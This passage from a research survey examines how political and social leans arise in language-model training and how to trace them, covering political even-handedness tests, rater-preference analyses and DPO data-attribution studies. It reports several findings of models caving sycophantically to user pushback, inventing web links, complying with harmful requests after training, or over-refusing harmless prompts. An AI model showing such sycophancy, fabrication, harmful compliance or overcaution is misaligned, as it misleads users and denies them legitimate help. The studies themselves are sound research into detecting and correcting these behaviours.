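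A forced choice can also create a preference where there was none. *Mind the Gap* (2026) let 24 models answer "equal preference" or "depends" when asked about their values. The models chose one of these two answers 48% to 100% of the time, depending on the model. An exchange rate calculated from forced choices may therefore exaggerate how firmly a model holds a view.

A further problem is that the utilities a tester recovers depend partly on which other options the model is offered. If a model picks an option by writing a single token, its choices follow the same kind of formula as the Bradley–Terry model, in which the odds between A and B depend only on those two options. Adding a plainly worse third option should therefore not change those odds, but *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) found that it often did.

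The stable ranking suggests that models have broad priorities and don't value everyone equally. But to claim that a model values one nationality at an exact multiple of another, researchers would need evidence from several settings, with a neutral option and the answers shown in both orders. Even a stable multiple wouldn't show that the model learned it from raters, since the base model could have learned it from its training text.

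### Defining political neutrality

In politics, people disagree about the baseline itself. Stray (2025), in *A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI*, argues that a model can change people's minds and still be neutral. In an experiment from early 2024 that Stray describes, conversations with language models made people up to two percentage points more likely to say they would vote for Joe Biden. Training a model to remove that effect would reward it for withholding good arguments, or even lying, whenever the truth might persuade someone. For Stray, whether a shift towards Biden is evidence of bias depends on how it came about.

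Stray instead proposes "maximum equal approval". On a controversial question, the best answer is the one that as many people as possible on each side would say fairly includes their view, provided that the same percentage of each side approves. A developer can measure this with a survey. In an invented example, three answers about a border policy get these approval rates:

| Answer | Left | Right |
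|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 60% |
| B | 70% | 70% |
| C | 50% | 50% |

Stray's rule selects B. A has the highest average approval, but the two sides approve of it at different rates, and both sides approve of C equally but less than they approve of B. The rule Huang and colleagues used for their public constitution multiplies the two approval rates, so it would select A, which scores 0.54 to B's 0.49. Two reasonable definitions of fairness to both sides can therefore reward different answers.

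Maximum equal approval has the advantage of relying on the judgment of the people concerned instead of a company's. But it can be difficult to decide what the sides are, since many issues have more than two. A side can also withhold approval from an accurate answer. If half of one camp accepts only an answer that repeats a false claim, the rule favors including that claim. Stray acknowledges that the process won't always give an ideal result and presents it as a default for cases where nobody has more specific knowledge.

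### The companies' own political tests

OpenAI and Anthropic measure something closer to whether models serve both political sides equally. *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (OpenAI, 2025) tests models on about 500 prompts covering 100 topics. Each topic has five versions, ranging from an emotionally charged liberal question to an emotionally charged conservative one. GPT-5 grades the answers for five faults: dismissing the user's view, amplifying it, offering political opinions as the model's own, covering one side more fully, and refusing without good reason.

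The older models o3 and GPT-4o scored up to 0.138 and 0.107 on a scale from 0 to 1, where lower is better. The GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower. OpenAI used its own Model Spec as the baseline and illustrated it with reference answers, but even those answers didn't score zero.

Most of the bias appeared in answers to the charged questions, and charged liberal questions drew more of it than charged conservative ones. The models may have preferred the liberal framing, though the liberal and conservative questions aren't exact counterparts. In one pair, the liberal user accuses the government of racism while children die at the border, and the conservative user says that the country is being invaded and asks for the military. If the liberal questions were more provocative, a model that tends to echo its user would show the same asymmetry without favouring liberals.

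OpenAI also estimates that fewer than 0.01% of ChatGPT's responses in ordinary use show signs of political bias. Most of ChatGPT's responses have nothing to do with politics. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) found that about 5.75% of its American conversations touched on politics, policy or social issues. If the same share of ChatGPT's responses were political, fewer than about 1 in 575 of those would show signs of bias. That would still be rare, though a user who discusses politics every day might see a few such responses a year.

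*Measuring political bias in Claude* (Anthropic, 2025) is closer to a true swap test. It used 1,350 pairs of prompts written from opposing political sides, such as requests for essays for and against the same policy. Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded a pair as even-handed if both answers were similarly helpful, detailed and well supported.

| Model | Even-handedness |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97% |
| Grok 4 | 96% |
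| Claude Opus 4.1 | 95% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94% |
| GPT-5 | 89% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 66% |

By this standard, a model may write a completely one-sided essay if it would do the same for the other side. Anthropic separately measured how often answers acknowledged opposing views. Claude Opus 4.1 did so 46% of the time and Claude Sonnet 4.5 35%. Someone who wants every answer to present each side would judge the models mainly by these lower figures.

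Anthropic used its own model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to grade competitors' models for even-handedness, which invites suspicion. GPT-5 gave the same verdict as Claude on 92% of these judgments, compared with 85% agreement between human graders in a similar exercise. The two models differed most over Llama 4. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*, GPT-5 sometimes rated a pair of answers as even-handed when one sounded helpful but didn't do what the user had asked. Llama's low score therefore depends partly on whether such an answer counts as unequal treatment. The scores also come from different setups, since Anthropic tested Claude with its usual standing instructions, which ask for political balance, and tested GPT-5 and Gemini without any.

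This test bears unusually directly on how a written principle becomes a disposition. Since early 2024, Anthropic has used reinforcement learning to reward Claude for answers that fit written character traits. One trait is to answer so that nobody could identify the model as conservative or liberal. Claude's high score is consistent with this training working, but Anthropic did not compare Claude with a version trained without the traits. Gemini scored slightly higher, so training on these traits isn't the only way to get a high score.

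Claude's scores later rose to 95% for Opus 4.7 and 96% for Sonnet 4.6, according to Anthropic's *Election safeguards update*. *Anthropic's 99% Even-Handedness Score and a 36-Pair Mirror-Prompt Test Beside It* (2026), from the AI-run site The Stochastic Parrot, reports that Anthropic announced scores of 99% for Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 in October 2026. The site also ran its own test of 36 mirrored pairs of prompts, and judges from outside Anthropic passed Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 on 34 to 36 of them. A test of 36 pairs is too small to distinguish a model that passes 99% of the time from one that passes 90%.

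The same site sent OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna one request, for an email to a neighbour, ten times for each party. The model declined to write the Republican version seven times and the Democratic version once. This clear asymmetry on one prompt could come from a general lean or from something peculiar to the wording.

### Swedish politics in 148,000 texts

Tests built around two American parties may not work elsewhere. *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance* (Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues, 2026) studied six models before Sweden's September 2026 election. It combined each of 107 political proposals, most of them from popular online voting guides, with 77 writing tasks, such as an opinion piece or a speech. Each combination had a neutral version, one that called the proposal a good idea and one that called it a bad idea, which made 148,302 requests across the six models. Another model,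 Gemini 2.5 Flash, classified each text on a scale from +2 (strongly for the proposal) to −2 (strongly against it). Human coders had not finished the planned check of these labels.

With neutral prompts, ChatGPT's model wrote mostly balanced text on 77 of the 107 proposals. Grok wrote mostly one-sided support for 50, and DeepSeek for 38. No model mostly opposed any proposal. This looks like agreement with whatever proposal is in the prompt, and the prompts' wording may have encouraged it. One "neutral" prompt called for an essay on why Sweden should adopt the euro, which most writers would take as a request to argue for it.

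Two politically opposed proposals, to introduce a third legal gender and to repeal Sweden's Gender Recognition Act, help separate a model's political lean from its tendency to support any proposal. Half the difference between the model's two scores roughly measures its conservative lean, and half their sum measures its tendency to support any proposal.

| | Third legal gender | Repeal the Act | Conservative lean | General agreement |
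|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok | −0.46 | +1.92 | 1.19 | 0.73 |
| Average of the other five | +0.83 | +0.79 | −0.02 | 0.81 |

The other five models supported both proposals about equally, so on average they showed no lean. Grok's overall support was nearly as high, but it clearly leaned conservative. Two proposals are a small sample, and they aren't exact opposites. Grok was also more supportive than the others of deporting immigrants for minor offences, banning burqas in public and imprisoning children.

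*Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (Chalmers University of Technology, 2026) reports a study in which Bruinsma and colleagues compared six models' scores with the positions of Sweden's eight parliamentary parties. The centre-left Social Democrats were closest to all six models, though for Grok they were practically tied with the centre-right Moderates. None of the differences between parties was statistically significant once the researchers corrected for the number of comparisons.

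However, a position near the middle can mean moderate opinions, a refusal to take sides, or support for both left-wing and right-wing proposals. The parties' positions were +2, +1, −1 or −2, never 0. A model that wrote perfectly balanced text on everything would score 0 throughout, so its distance from a party would be the average strength of that party's positions. It would look closest to the party with the mildest answers, whether on the left or the right.

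Moa Johansson, one of the researchers, links Grok's difference to Elon Musk's stated wish for the model to reflect his political views more closely. Business Insider's reporting on xAI's instructions to its reviewers makes this plausible. But the researchers examined only finished models, and the reviewers' ratings, other training data and standing instructions could all have contributed to the difference.

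### Who is asking

Most of these tests send isolated prompts to a model, but ChatGPT can remember what a user said in earlier conversations. The Algorithms+Elections Project's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026), from Princeton, tested the effect of this memory in the last days before the American midterm elections. The project recruited 160 ChatGPT users in five states with competitive Senate races. Each user's account received the same political questions twice with memory on and twice with it off. Two AI judges, which were not told which answers had used memory, rated the answers from −3 (favouring the Democratic side) to +3 (favouring the Republican side).

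ChatGPT rarely gives exactly the same answer twice, so the researchers measured ordinary variation by asking twice in each condition. Memory increased the difference between answers by 0.12 standard deviations beyond that variation, or about 0.1 points on the seven-point scale. On average, answers moved 0.10 standard deviations towards the user's own party. Both effects are small, and the analysis is preliminary. The judges found an outright recommendation in only 2 of 576 answers to requests for voting advice. The slant seemed to come from what the answers emphasised, since their tone and sources hardly differed.

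The baseline is the answer the same user would have got without memory. This isolates the effect of personalisation well, but it doesn't show that the baseline answer was neutral. If ChatGPT already leaned slightly towards the Democrats without memory, remembering a Republican's views might have made its answer more balanced. In one example from Ohio, the answer given to a Republican moved from −1.5 without memory to 0 with it. The answer given to a Democrat in Michigan moved from 0 to −3 and recommended the Democratic candidate.

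As with sycophancy, an average over all users could hide this effect, and a swap test of the deposit dispute would have the same problem. Suppose a tester keeps the facts the same but has the tenant ask in half the conversations and the landlord in the other half, with these invented results:

| Who asks | Answers siding with the tenant |
|---|---|
| The tenant | 80% |
| The landlord | 40% |

The average is 60%, so the model leans towards tenants by 10 percentage points. It also leans towards whoever is asking by 20 points, half the 40-point difference between the rows. If only tenants had asked, the tester would have measured a lean of 30 points and might have attributed all of it to a guideline about protecting the weaker party. If the results had been 70% and 30%, the model would have had no lean towards tenants, but it would still have told most users on both sides that they were right.

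## Recovering the rule that raters followed

A swap test can show that a model leans towards tenants, but not why. To look for the cause, a developer can work out which rule best predicts the raters' choices in the finished labels and compare it with the written guideline. If the guideline requires equal treatment but "choose the answer that helps the tenant" predicts the labels better, the problem began before training. Tracing the lean to particular training examples is a separate task.

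No one can read a few hundred thousand pairs with a question like this in mind, so researchers have tried to automate the search.

### Having a model guess the principles

Constitutional AI starts with principles and uses them to produce labels. Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Constitutional AI*, run the process backwards.

1. A language model reads a preference pair with its label and proposes principles that would explain the choice, such as "select the more polite output". It does this for every pair.
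2. A program groups principles with similar meanings and keeps one from each group.
3. The model applies each remaining principle to each pair, and votes for one of the answers or marks the principle as not relevant.
4. The program drops principles that are relevant to fewer than 10% of pairs. It ranks the rest by correct votes minus incorrect votes and keeps the top few as a constitution.
5. As a test, a model labels new pairs with the constitution in its prompt, and the researchers count how often it matches the raters.

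On AlpacaEval, a set of 648 pairs each judged by four people, GPT-4o matched the raters about as well with a constitution as without one. This result is weak evidence about the constitution's effect, because GPT-4o's default preferences were already similar to the raters'. In a harder test with every label reversed, GPT-4o matched 27% of the labels without a constitution and 66% with one derived from just 65 pairs. So the method can recover a rule that conflicts with the model's default preferences, at least when the rule affects the whole dataset.

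A good match with the labels can make a list of principles look better than it is. Clifford and colleagues point out that a model acting as judge can fill gaps in a vague list with its own preferences, which a majority vote of the principles can't do. In their comparison, the judges matched 64.5% of new labels and the vote matched 60.7%. The researchers then improved the principles by dropping weak candidates early and rewriting mediocre ones based on cases where they had succeeded or failed. The vote rose to 64.6%, close to the judges' 65.5%, which suggests that the better principles left fewer gaps for the judges to fill. Different models still disagreed about how to apply a given principle almost as often as before.

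Findeis and colleagues also used their method to look for bias. They generated 400 principles, picked out suspicious ones by hand and tested them on about 13,000 pairs. One principle was to select the answer that "lacks neutrality in political matters". It matched only 38.9% of the relevant labels in PRISM, so those raters mostly preferred the neutral answer. It matched 49.6% on Chatbot Arena, a public site where visitors compare chatbots, so raters there showed no clear preference.

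The standard procedure would have discarded this principle because it was relevant to only 9.8% of the PRISM pairs and 2.7% of the Arena pairs. The ranking also puts rare principles at a disadvantage. Favouring overlong answers applied to nearly all the Arena pairs and was right on 57.1% of those, for a net gain of about 14 correct votes per 100 pairs. A fairness principle that applies to 2% of pairs can gain at most 2 votes per 100, even if it is right every time.

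Findeis and colleagues acknowledge this weakness. They found no direct evidence of social or cultural bias, such as gender or minority bias, in their constitutions, but they attribute this to the small datasets and the focus on broad principles. Such biases tend to affect few pairs, and the same choices often have another explanation. Findeis and colleagues therefore warn against treating the lack of bias in a constitution as proof that the data is unbiased. They also make no claim about what the raters were thinking, since very different constitutions can reproduce the same labels equally well.

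### What the pairs can measure and what the raters preferred

*What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2025) starts from the answers instead of the labels. It distinguishes measurable preferences, the ways the two answers in a pair differ, from expressed preferences, the differences that predict which answer raters chose. If both answers to every deposit dispute side with the tenant, the dataset can't show whether raters favor tenants or landlords.

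1. A program turns each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and subtracts one list from the other. A sparse autoencoder breaks the difference into 32 features, of which about four are active in a typical pair.
2. A language model reads five pairs in which a feature is strong and describes it in a phrase. A second model uses that phrase to judge 300 other pairs, and the researchers keep the feature only if those judgments track its strength.
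3. A regression estimates how each feature affects the chance that raters choose answer A:

P(rater chooses A) = σ(α + β*z* + γℓ)

Here *z* is the strength of the feature in A relative to B, and ℓ is the difference in their lengths. The function σ turns any number into a probability, as in the Bradley–Terry formula, and β is the effect of the feature after accounting for length (not the β that sets the training penalty). The researchers convert this effect into a change in win rate.

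They applied the method to seven datasets, leaving out questions with an objectively correct answer. The table gives one feature from each.

| Dataset | Feature of an answer | Change in win rate, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| LMArena (formerly Chatbot Arena) | Refuses the request | −31 |
| HH-RLHF | Engages with a violent or illegal request instead of refusing | −14 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | Fulfils a harmful request instead of refusing | −34 |
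| Tülu 3 mixture | Fulfils a request that breaks content guidelines instead of refusing | +10 |
| PRISM | Won't give personal opinions on controversial topics | −14 |
| Community Alignment | Emphasises sustainability | −34 |
| Reddit | Gives a definitive answer | +8 |

A developer who pools these datasets therefore combines contradictory preferences about refusal. On LMArena, the refusal feature was strongest in pairs where one answer refused a toxic request and the other complied, and visitors overwhelmingly chose the one that complied.

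Movva and colleagues then reversed the labels of the 1,000 LMArena pairs where this feature was strongest and trained a small reward model on the result. Its accuracy on the safety part of the RewardBench 2 test rose from 8.9% to 46.2%, where guessing would give 25%. This is the "37%" safety gain in the paper, which is in percentage points and was measured on a reward model, not a finished assistant. Other abilities did not get detectably worse. But the relabelling replaced the LMArena visitors' judgment with the researchers'. One pair concerns a darkly comic interview with a plane-crash survivor who has apparently eaten the other passengers, and not everyone would want a model to refuse that. Before using such labels, a developer should check whether they make a model refuse harmless prompts like those in XSTest.

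The sustainability result shows how easily a feature can mislead. About three quarters of the Community Alignment raters placed themselves in the political centre or on the left, so hostility to environmentalism probably doesn't explain it. The losing answers brought up sustainability unprompted, for example when a user asked for formal outfits. A reward model could still learn to penalise any mention of sustainability, just as it might learn to penalise the name of a group.

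For HH-RLHF, the analysis found that deflecting or expressing uncertainty lowered an answer's win rate by 14 points. Yet Bai and colleagues thought Anthropic's harmlessness raters had favoured evasive answers. Both claims could be right, because HH-RLHF also contains choices made for helpfulness. Anyone comparing labels with a guideline should therefore analyse the labels from each guideline separately.

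The features are more reliable on some datasets than others. On average, they achieved about two thirds of a reward model's improvement over guessing, but only 30% on HH-RLHF. Their descriptions are also imprecise, since two PRISM features that both amount to "neutral tone, no personal opinions" had estimated effects of +5 and −8 points. Still, when the researchers compared the ten leading features from each method on five datasets, 43 of their 50 significantly predicted the labels, compared with 28 of 50 from Inverse Constitutional AI. That method also missed the LMArena visitors' preference for unsafe answers.

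### Forecasting what DPO will strengthen

A rule that predicts the labels may not be the one a model learns. In *Anatomy of Post-Training*, Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026) try to forecast what a model will learn. They work at Goodfire, a company that sells interpretability tools. Goodfire's *Predictive Data Debugging* reports the result as an R-squared of 0.9 between the forecast and what the model learned, where 1 would mean that the forecasts accounted for all the variation in the outcomes.

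The researchers worked with Dolci, a public set of about 260,000 preference pairs used to train Ai2's OLMo models. They instruction-tuned Llama-3.1-8B, then ran the chosen and rejected answers through it and recorded which of its internal features were active. They grouped features that tend to occur together. If a group was more active in chosen answers than in rejected ones, they forecast that DPO would strengthen it. After DPO, they had the old and new versions of the model answer prompts from Dolci and measured how much each group had changed.

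The 0.9 refers to changes in groups of internal features, measured on prompts from across the whole training dataset. It doesn't mean that the researchers could forecast 90% of a model's behaviours, or how it would treat unfamiliar prompts. For forecasts tied to a particular kind of prompt, R-squared was 0.58. Many of those kinds each made up only about 0.1% of the data, or roughly 260 pairs. Deposit disputes would probably be that rare, so 0.58 is the better guide to how well the method would forecast a lean towards tenants.

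The forecasts did reveal behaviors that Dolci's makers surely didn't intend to teach. Some pairs rewarded compliance with dangerous requests framed as fiction, and the model complied with more harmful requests after DPO. It also refused fewer harmless ones, so DPO seems to have made it less likely to refuse in general. Goodfire reports the same loss of safeguards after training on Tülu 3 data, which is consistent with the +10 in the table. Other pairs trained the model to flatter users who asked pseudo-profound questions about physics, or to make up web links on sensitive subjects.

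To stop a model learning such a lesson, Bhalla and colleagues tried several remedies, including removing the pairs responsible and changing the reward:

new reward = old reward − λ × (strength of the unwanted feature)

A larger λ discourages the feature more. Changing the reward was the most consistent way to restore refusals of harmful requests without adding refusals of harmless ones. Narrow habits were harder to change. The best remedy reduced all four targeted habits, but only the drop in invented links was statistically significant, and many such links remained. Remedies also affected habits they did not target. For instance, suppressing bold type tended to reduce emojis and tables too. Similarly, a developer who penalised siding with tenants might produce a model that shows tenants less sympathy.

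### Labels that change over time

The rule that raters follow may change. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, suggest that raters under prolonged stress, for example from reading distressing material, may come to prefer answers that offer immediate comfort and validation. The paper contains a hypothesis, five predictions and a plan for a pilot study, but no data.

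Their arithmetic shows why a modest effect could matter. Suppose 20% of labels come from stressed raters, who are 15 percentage points more likely to choose the comforting answer. An even split becomes 53 to 47 in favor of the comforting answer. Under the formula for optimal training, with a penalty of 0.1, a model that comforted users half the time before training would do so about 77% of the time afterward. These percentages are illustrative, and nobody has shown that the effect exists in preference data.

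The proposal's more immediately useful suggestion is to look for sudden changes in the labels when a company updates its instructions, changes contractor or switches to a new model. If raters' choices on the same kinds of pairs shift when a fairness clause changes, and nothing else changed that week, the clause is a likely cause. This is better evidence than a correlation in one pooled dataset, but the company has to store a date and a guideline version with every label.

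### Comparing the labels with a fairness guideline

The guideline suggested earlier for deposit disputes tells raters to hold a tenant and a landlord to the same standard of evidence. General searches could easily miss a tendency to favour one side on so narrow a subject, so an auditor should name the features to check in advance. The most obvious is which party an answer supports. Others are whether it demands proof from only one party, generalises about tenants or landlords, gives both cases, or is gentler with one side. The auditor also needs to record the answer's length, its legal accuracy and who is asking. Movva and colleagues' features come from the answers alone, so they may not distinguish an answer that supports tenants from one that supports the user.

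The tenant may usually be right, so an analysis of raters' choices has to account for legal accuracy. In this invented example, each of 1,000 pairs contains one answer favoring the tenant and one favoring the landlord. The table shows how often raters choose the tenant's answer if they only follow the law, with some errors, and if they also give tenants the benefit of the doubt when the landlord is right.

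| Who is legally right | Pairs | Wins for the tenant if raters follow the law | Wins for the tenant if raters also favour tenants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tenant | 900 | 720 (80%) | 720 (80%) |
| Landlord | 100 | 20 (20%) | 45 (45%) |
| Total | 1,000 | 740 (74%) | 765 (76.5%) |

The totals are nearly the same. All the evidence of a lean is in the 100 pairs where the landlord is right. With only ten such pairs, the auditor could hardly tell the two groups of raters apart.

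If there is a lean, the auditor still has to find out whether the raters misread a good rule or faithfully followed a poor one. "Protect the party with less power", for example, could lead a conscientious rater to back a tenant who had wrecked the flat. To find out, the auditor can take a sample of the suspicious pairs and have the guideline's authors judge them without seeing the labels. Several careful readers who know only the text should judge them too. Suppose the raters chose the tenant's side over a balanced answer:

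| Readers of the text choose | Authors choose | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| The tenant's side | The balanced answer | The rule is poor and the raters followed it |
| The balanced answer | The balanced answer | The raters misread or ignored the rule |
| No agreement | The balanced answer | The rule is too vague |
| The tenant's side | The tenant's side | The labels are what the company wanted |

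A poor rule needs rewriting, while raters who misread a rule need better training or examples. If raters followed the rule as the company intended, anyone who objects to the lean is objecting to the company's policy, not its raters. AI models could be some of the readers. Clifford and colleagues suggest flagging pairs on which models disagree, since the text evidently doesn't settle them. But agreement between models may only mean that they share a bias.

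Asking raters to explain some of their choices also helps, though their explanations are far from a complete record of why they chose as they did. In Community Alignment, 60.4% of raters' written explanations matched at least one feature active in the pair, compared with 33.3% for features picked at random from the inactive ones.

None of this can make up for pairs that lack the relevant contrast. PRISM and Community Alignment gave participants the same instruction, to start conversations about values. PRISM took its answers from 21 models, and they differed mainly in style and in whether they engaged with the question. Community Alignment had one model write four answers expressing diverse values, so its raters could choose between, say, traditional and unconventional advice. PRISM's labels can show that people dislike evasive answers about abortion, but they reveal much less about which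 values people want in an answer.

For rival rules to predict different labels under the deposit guideline, the pairs would have to include landlords who are in the right, tenants who are richer than their landlords, and balanced answers without careless remarks. Comparing the answers requires no labels, so a developer can check whether any of these cases are missing and add them before paying raters.

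## Finding which training examples produced a disposition

Comparing the labels with the guideline can show that raters favoured tenants, but not that their choices made the finished model favour them. To show that, a researcher has to trace the model's behaviour back to the training examples that caused it, which is called data attribution. The surest check is to remove or change the suspected examples, retrain the model and see whether the behaviour goes away.

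### Matching a change in the model to a difference between answers

Frank Xiao and Santiago Aranguri describe one such method in Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (2026). The method uses activations, the numbers a model computes internally as it reads text. They compared two versions of Ai2's OLMo 2 7B, saved just before and just after DPO. The later version complied with some harmful requests that the earlier one had refused.

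1. Take 150 requests that the earlier version refuses and the later version answers. Have the earlier version read both replies, average its activations over each reply, and subtract the refusal's average from the compliant reply's. The mean of the 150 differences is a list of numbers, *v*, that represents the change in behaviour.
2. Do the same for every preference pair in the DPO data, subtracting the activations for the rejected answer from those for the chosen answer. Call the result *d*.
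3. Score each pair by how closely the two lists point in the same direction:

score = (*d* · *v*) / (|*d*| × |*v*|)

4. Rank the pairs by score, remove or relabel those at the top, and repeat DPO from the earlier version.

A score of 1 means that preferring the chosen answer to the rejected one pushes the model in exactly the direction its behaviour changed. A score of 0 means no relation, and −1 means the opposite direction. Scores in the OLMo 2 data ranged from −0.63 to 0.59. In the five highest-scoring pairs, the chosen answer went along with a crude or mocking request and the rejected answer refused. In the five lowest-scoring pairs, the chosen answer refused.

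Removing the top 30,000 of 378,000 pairs cut the unwanted behaviour by 63%, measured on 120 requests from real conversations. Keeping those pairs but switching their labels cut it by 78%, but made the model slightly worse at school mathematics. Both changes made the model slightly more likely to refuse harmless requests. Xiao and Aranguri also ranked the pairs by asking GPT-5-mini how toxic each answer was, and by a gradient-based estimate of how a little extra training on each pair would change the behaviour. These rankings worked better than the first when the researchers removed only a few pairs, but worse when they removed 30,000.

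This is much stronger evidence than a correlation, because the researchers changed the data and retrained. The test is also unusually realistic, because the behaviour arose by itself in a normal training run. Researchers often plant bad examples and check whether a method finds them, since, as *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2025) points out, nobody knows the true causes in ordinary training data. The comparison was possible because Ai2 releases intermediate versions of its models as well as the training data.

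The labels came from an AI rater, GPT-4o, which scored answers from a pool of 20 models against a rubric. The best-scoring answer became the chosen one, and the rejected answer was picked at random from the rest. The evidence therefore links the model's behaviour to the rater's choices, but not to the rubric, which Xiao and Aranguri did not vary. The behaviour also depended on which models wrote the answers. It fell by 84% when the researchers dropped every pair containing an answer from the four models that seemed most responsible.

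To trace a lean towards tenants, a developer could replace the 150 requests with disputes in which the earlier version was balanced and the later one sided with the tenant. The top-ranked pairs might concern deposits, or something unexpected, such as complaints about airlines. Methods that use only the labels can't connect the lean to these pairs. TURF does so by comparing descriptions of texts instead of the model's own activity. A related approach is applied one step earlier, to the reward model. *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions* (2025) reports that gradient-based scores can detect raters' biases there.

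### A habit spread across the whole dataset

The same method failed on sycophancy. Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, asked versions of OLMo 3 7B factual questions, then challenged the correct answers with remarks such as "Are you sure?" The model switched to a wrong answer 12% of the time before DPO and 32% of the time after it. The researchers ranked the roughly 260,000 preference pairs by activation differences, but removing up to 60,000 of them had little effect.

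They also read the pairs and found none that could have produced the disposition. Only 11 pairs involved a user correcting a fact, and none of those showed the model caving in. Chosen answers agreed with the user's stance slightly less often than rejected ones (5.9% versus 6.4%).

The sycophancy seems to have come from the choice of models that wrote the answers. In about half of the data, a large Qwen model had written every chosen answer and a very small one every rejected answer. Nobody had judged these answers, on the assumption that the large model's would be better. When tested, the large model was also 22.5 times as sycophantic as the small one. Training on this half alone produced a sycophancy rate of 35%. When Blank and colleagues reversed the labels, so that the small model's answers became the chosen ones, the rate fell to 0.6%. Across 15 pairings of models, the ratio between the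 two models' sycophancy rates accounted for about three quarters of the variation in the trained model's rate.

Removal fails in such a case because each pair contributes too little. Suppose a habit results from a total push of 1,000 units. If 1,000 pairs supply one unit each, removing them eliminates the whole push. But if 100,000 pairs supply 0.01 units each, removing 10,000 of them leaves 90% of it. In the OLMo 3 data, removing pairs may reduce the effect even less, since 75,000 pairs were enough to produce all of it.

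The finding suggests that a fairness guideline could indirectly lead a model to take sides. If a clause about respectful language leads raters to prefer answers from a model that also happens to side with tenants, the model trained on their preferences could learn to side with tenants too, even from pairs that never mention housing. An auditor who checked the labels against the clause would find that the raters had applied it correctly.

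### Removing examples without removing the lean

Rosser and Lee tested habits closer to fairness in *Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect* (2026). They took OLMo 3 7B before its post-training and trained it on about 25,000 example conversations, a 1% sample of Ai2's post-training data. To save money, they kept the model's original weights fixed and trained only a small set of added weights, called an adapter. They then measured seven behaviours, including a liberal lean, two-sided framing, bold type, telling users that their feelings are valid, and refusing harmful requests.

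The researchers scored every training example for its likely contribution to each behaviour, using an AI judge, gradients, activation differences, and a probe (a simple classifier that reads the model's activations). They removed the top 10% or 25%, retrained the model, and compared the result with removing the same number of examples at random. Targeted removal hardly helped reduce liberal lean or two-sided framing. Only about 0.2% of the examples included a statement that someone's feelings or concerns were valid, yet removing the top 10% did not stop the model from making such statements. Even when trained on text with every bold marker deleted, the model used bold type as often as before.

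Training on coding problems alone also produced the liberal lean and the two-sided framing, so a political lean does not have to come from political examples.

Refusal was the exception. Removing the examples that the judge or the probe ranked highest reduced it. Training on code alone did not produce refusal, but adding the flagged examples to the coding data did. This fits the OLMo 2 result, which also concerned refusal.

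The methods themselves had some use. As a positive control, Rosser and Lee trained a model on 6,000 examples of risky financial advice mixed with 6,000 harmless conversations, which made it broadly misaligned. They then had each method choose 6,000 examples to remove.

| How the researchers chose what to remove | Bad examples removed | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing removed | 0 | 18.72% |
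| At random | 3,019 | 13.94% |
| Gradients | 4,249 | 12.15% |
| Activation differences | 4,058 | 6.14% |
| Probe | 4,583 | 2.65% |
| AI judge | 5,837 | 0% |
| Known source of each example | 6,000 | 0% |

Filtering by activation differences removed fewer bad examples than filtering by gradients but reduced misalignment more, so the examples it removed may have mattered more. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues, 2026) found direct evidence that some bad examples matter more than others. A model trained on nearly 6,000 pieces of bad career advice gave misaligned answers about 45% of the time. Training without the most influential fifth of the data lowered the rate to about 40%, while training without the least influential fifth raised it to almost 55%, even though every example removed was bad advice. The most influential examples also differed from model to model,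 so a list made for one model may not apply to the next.

The control was easy to trace, however, because half of its data was bad and came from one recognisable source. A failure to trace liberal lean could mean that the lean has no such source, or that the methods can't find a subtler one.

Rosser and Lee favour the idea that the model already had an assistant character before they trained it. An earlier training stage had included a great deal of code, reasoning and instruction data, some of it from Tülu 3. Almost any set of assistant-like examples would then bring out this character, along with its political lean. In support, starting the model's reasoning with "Okay," before their training was enough to move it towards the trained model on every behaviour, though refusal itself did not increase. Filtering also worked somewhat better when they started from a version that had not been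 through the earlier stage. They acknowledge that every example may instead contribute a little, as the sycophancy data seem to have done.

Bhalla and colleagues had a similar problem with preference pairs. They removed pairs that seemed to teach a model to write questionable fan fiction, but DPO still made the model somewhat more likely to write it. The supervised data from the previous stage contained many more such stories.

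A full training run on preference pairs could give a different result from this null one. Rosser and Lee removed supervised examples, which a model learns to imitate, whereas a fairness guideline usually acts through preference pairs. They also trained only a small adapter, and the resulting assistant gave usable answers 49% of the time, compared with 98% for Ai2's finished model. Some of the behaviours they tried to remove may therefore have been little more than the ability to answer a question at all.

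If a company removed every pair rated under its fairness clause and the lean survived, the clause could still have contributed, because two causes can each be enough to produce a lean. Removing the pairs shows whether they were necessary. To learn whether they were sufficient, the company would also have to add them to a model that lacked the lean, as Rosser and Lee did with refusals.

### Every ranking has a top

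*Where Do LLM Values Come From?* (2026) questions how much attribution explains even when it works. It follows OLMo 3 7B Instruct through its training, using the requests that Zhang, Sleight and colleagues wrote to set pairs of values against each other. At each stage, the researchers recorded which value the model favoured in its answers to 43,960 requests, and ranked 265 values with the Bradley–Terry formula.

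The ranking changed most during instruction tuning and DPO, and little during the final reinforcement learning, which rewarded only answers that a program could check. Values related to safety, such as responsiveness to trauma, rose during instruction tuning and fell again during DPO.

*Where Does Olmo Get Its Values?*, a shorter account by Sun, Conmy and Engels, reports that activation differences in the DPO pairs predicted the changes in the ranking without any training (rank correlation 0.741). But most of the change during DPO came from the model refusing less. For some values in the test, the answer that counted as most supportive was nearly always a refusal. An auditor of fairness could also mistake fewer refusals for a change in values. If a test treats refusing a request as a sign of commitment to equality, a model that starts answering more requests will score as less committed to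 equality.

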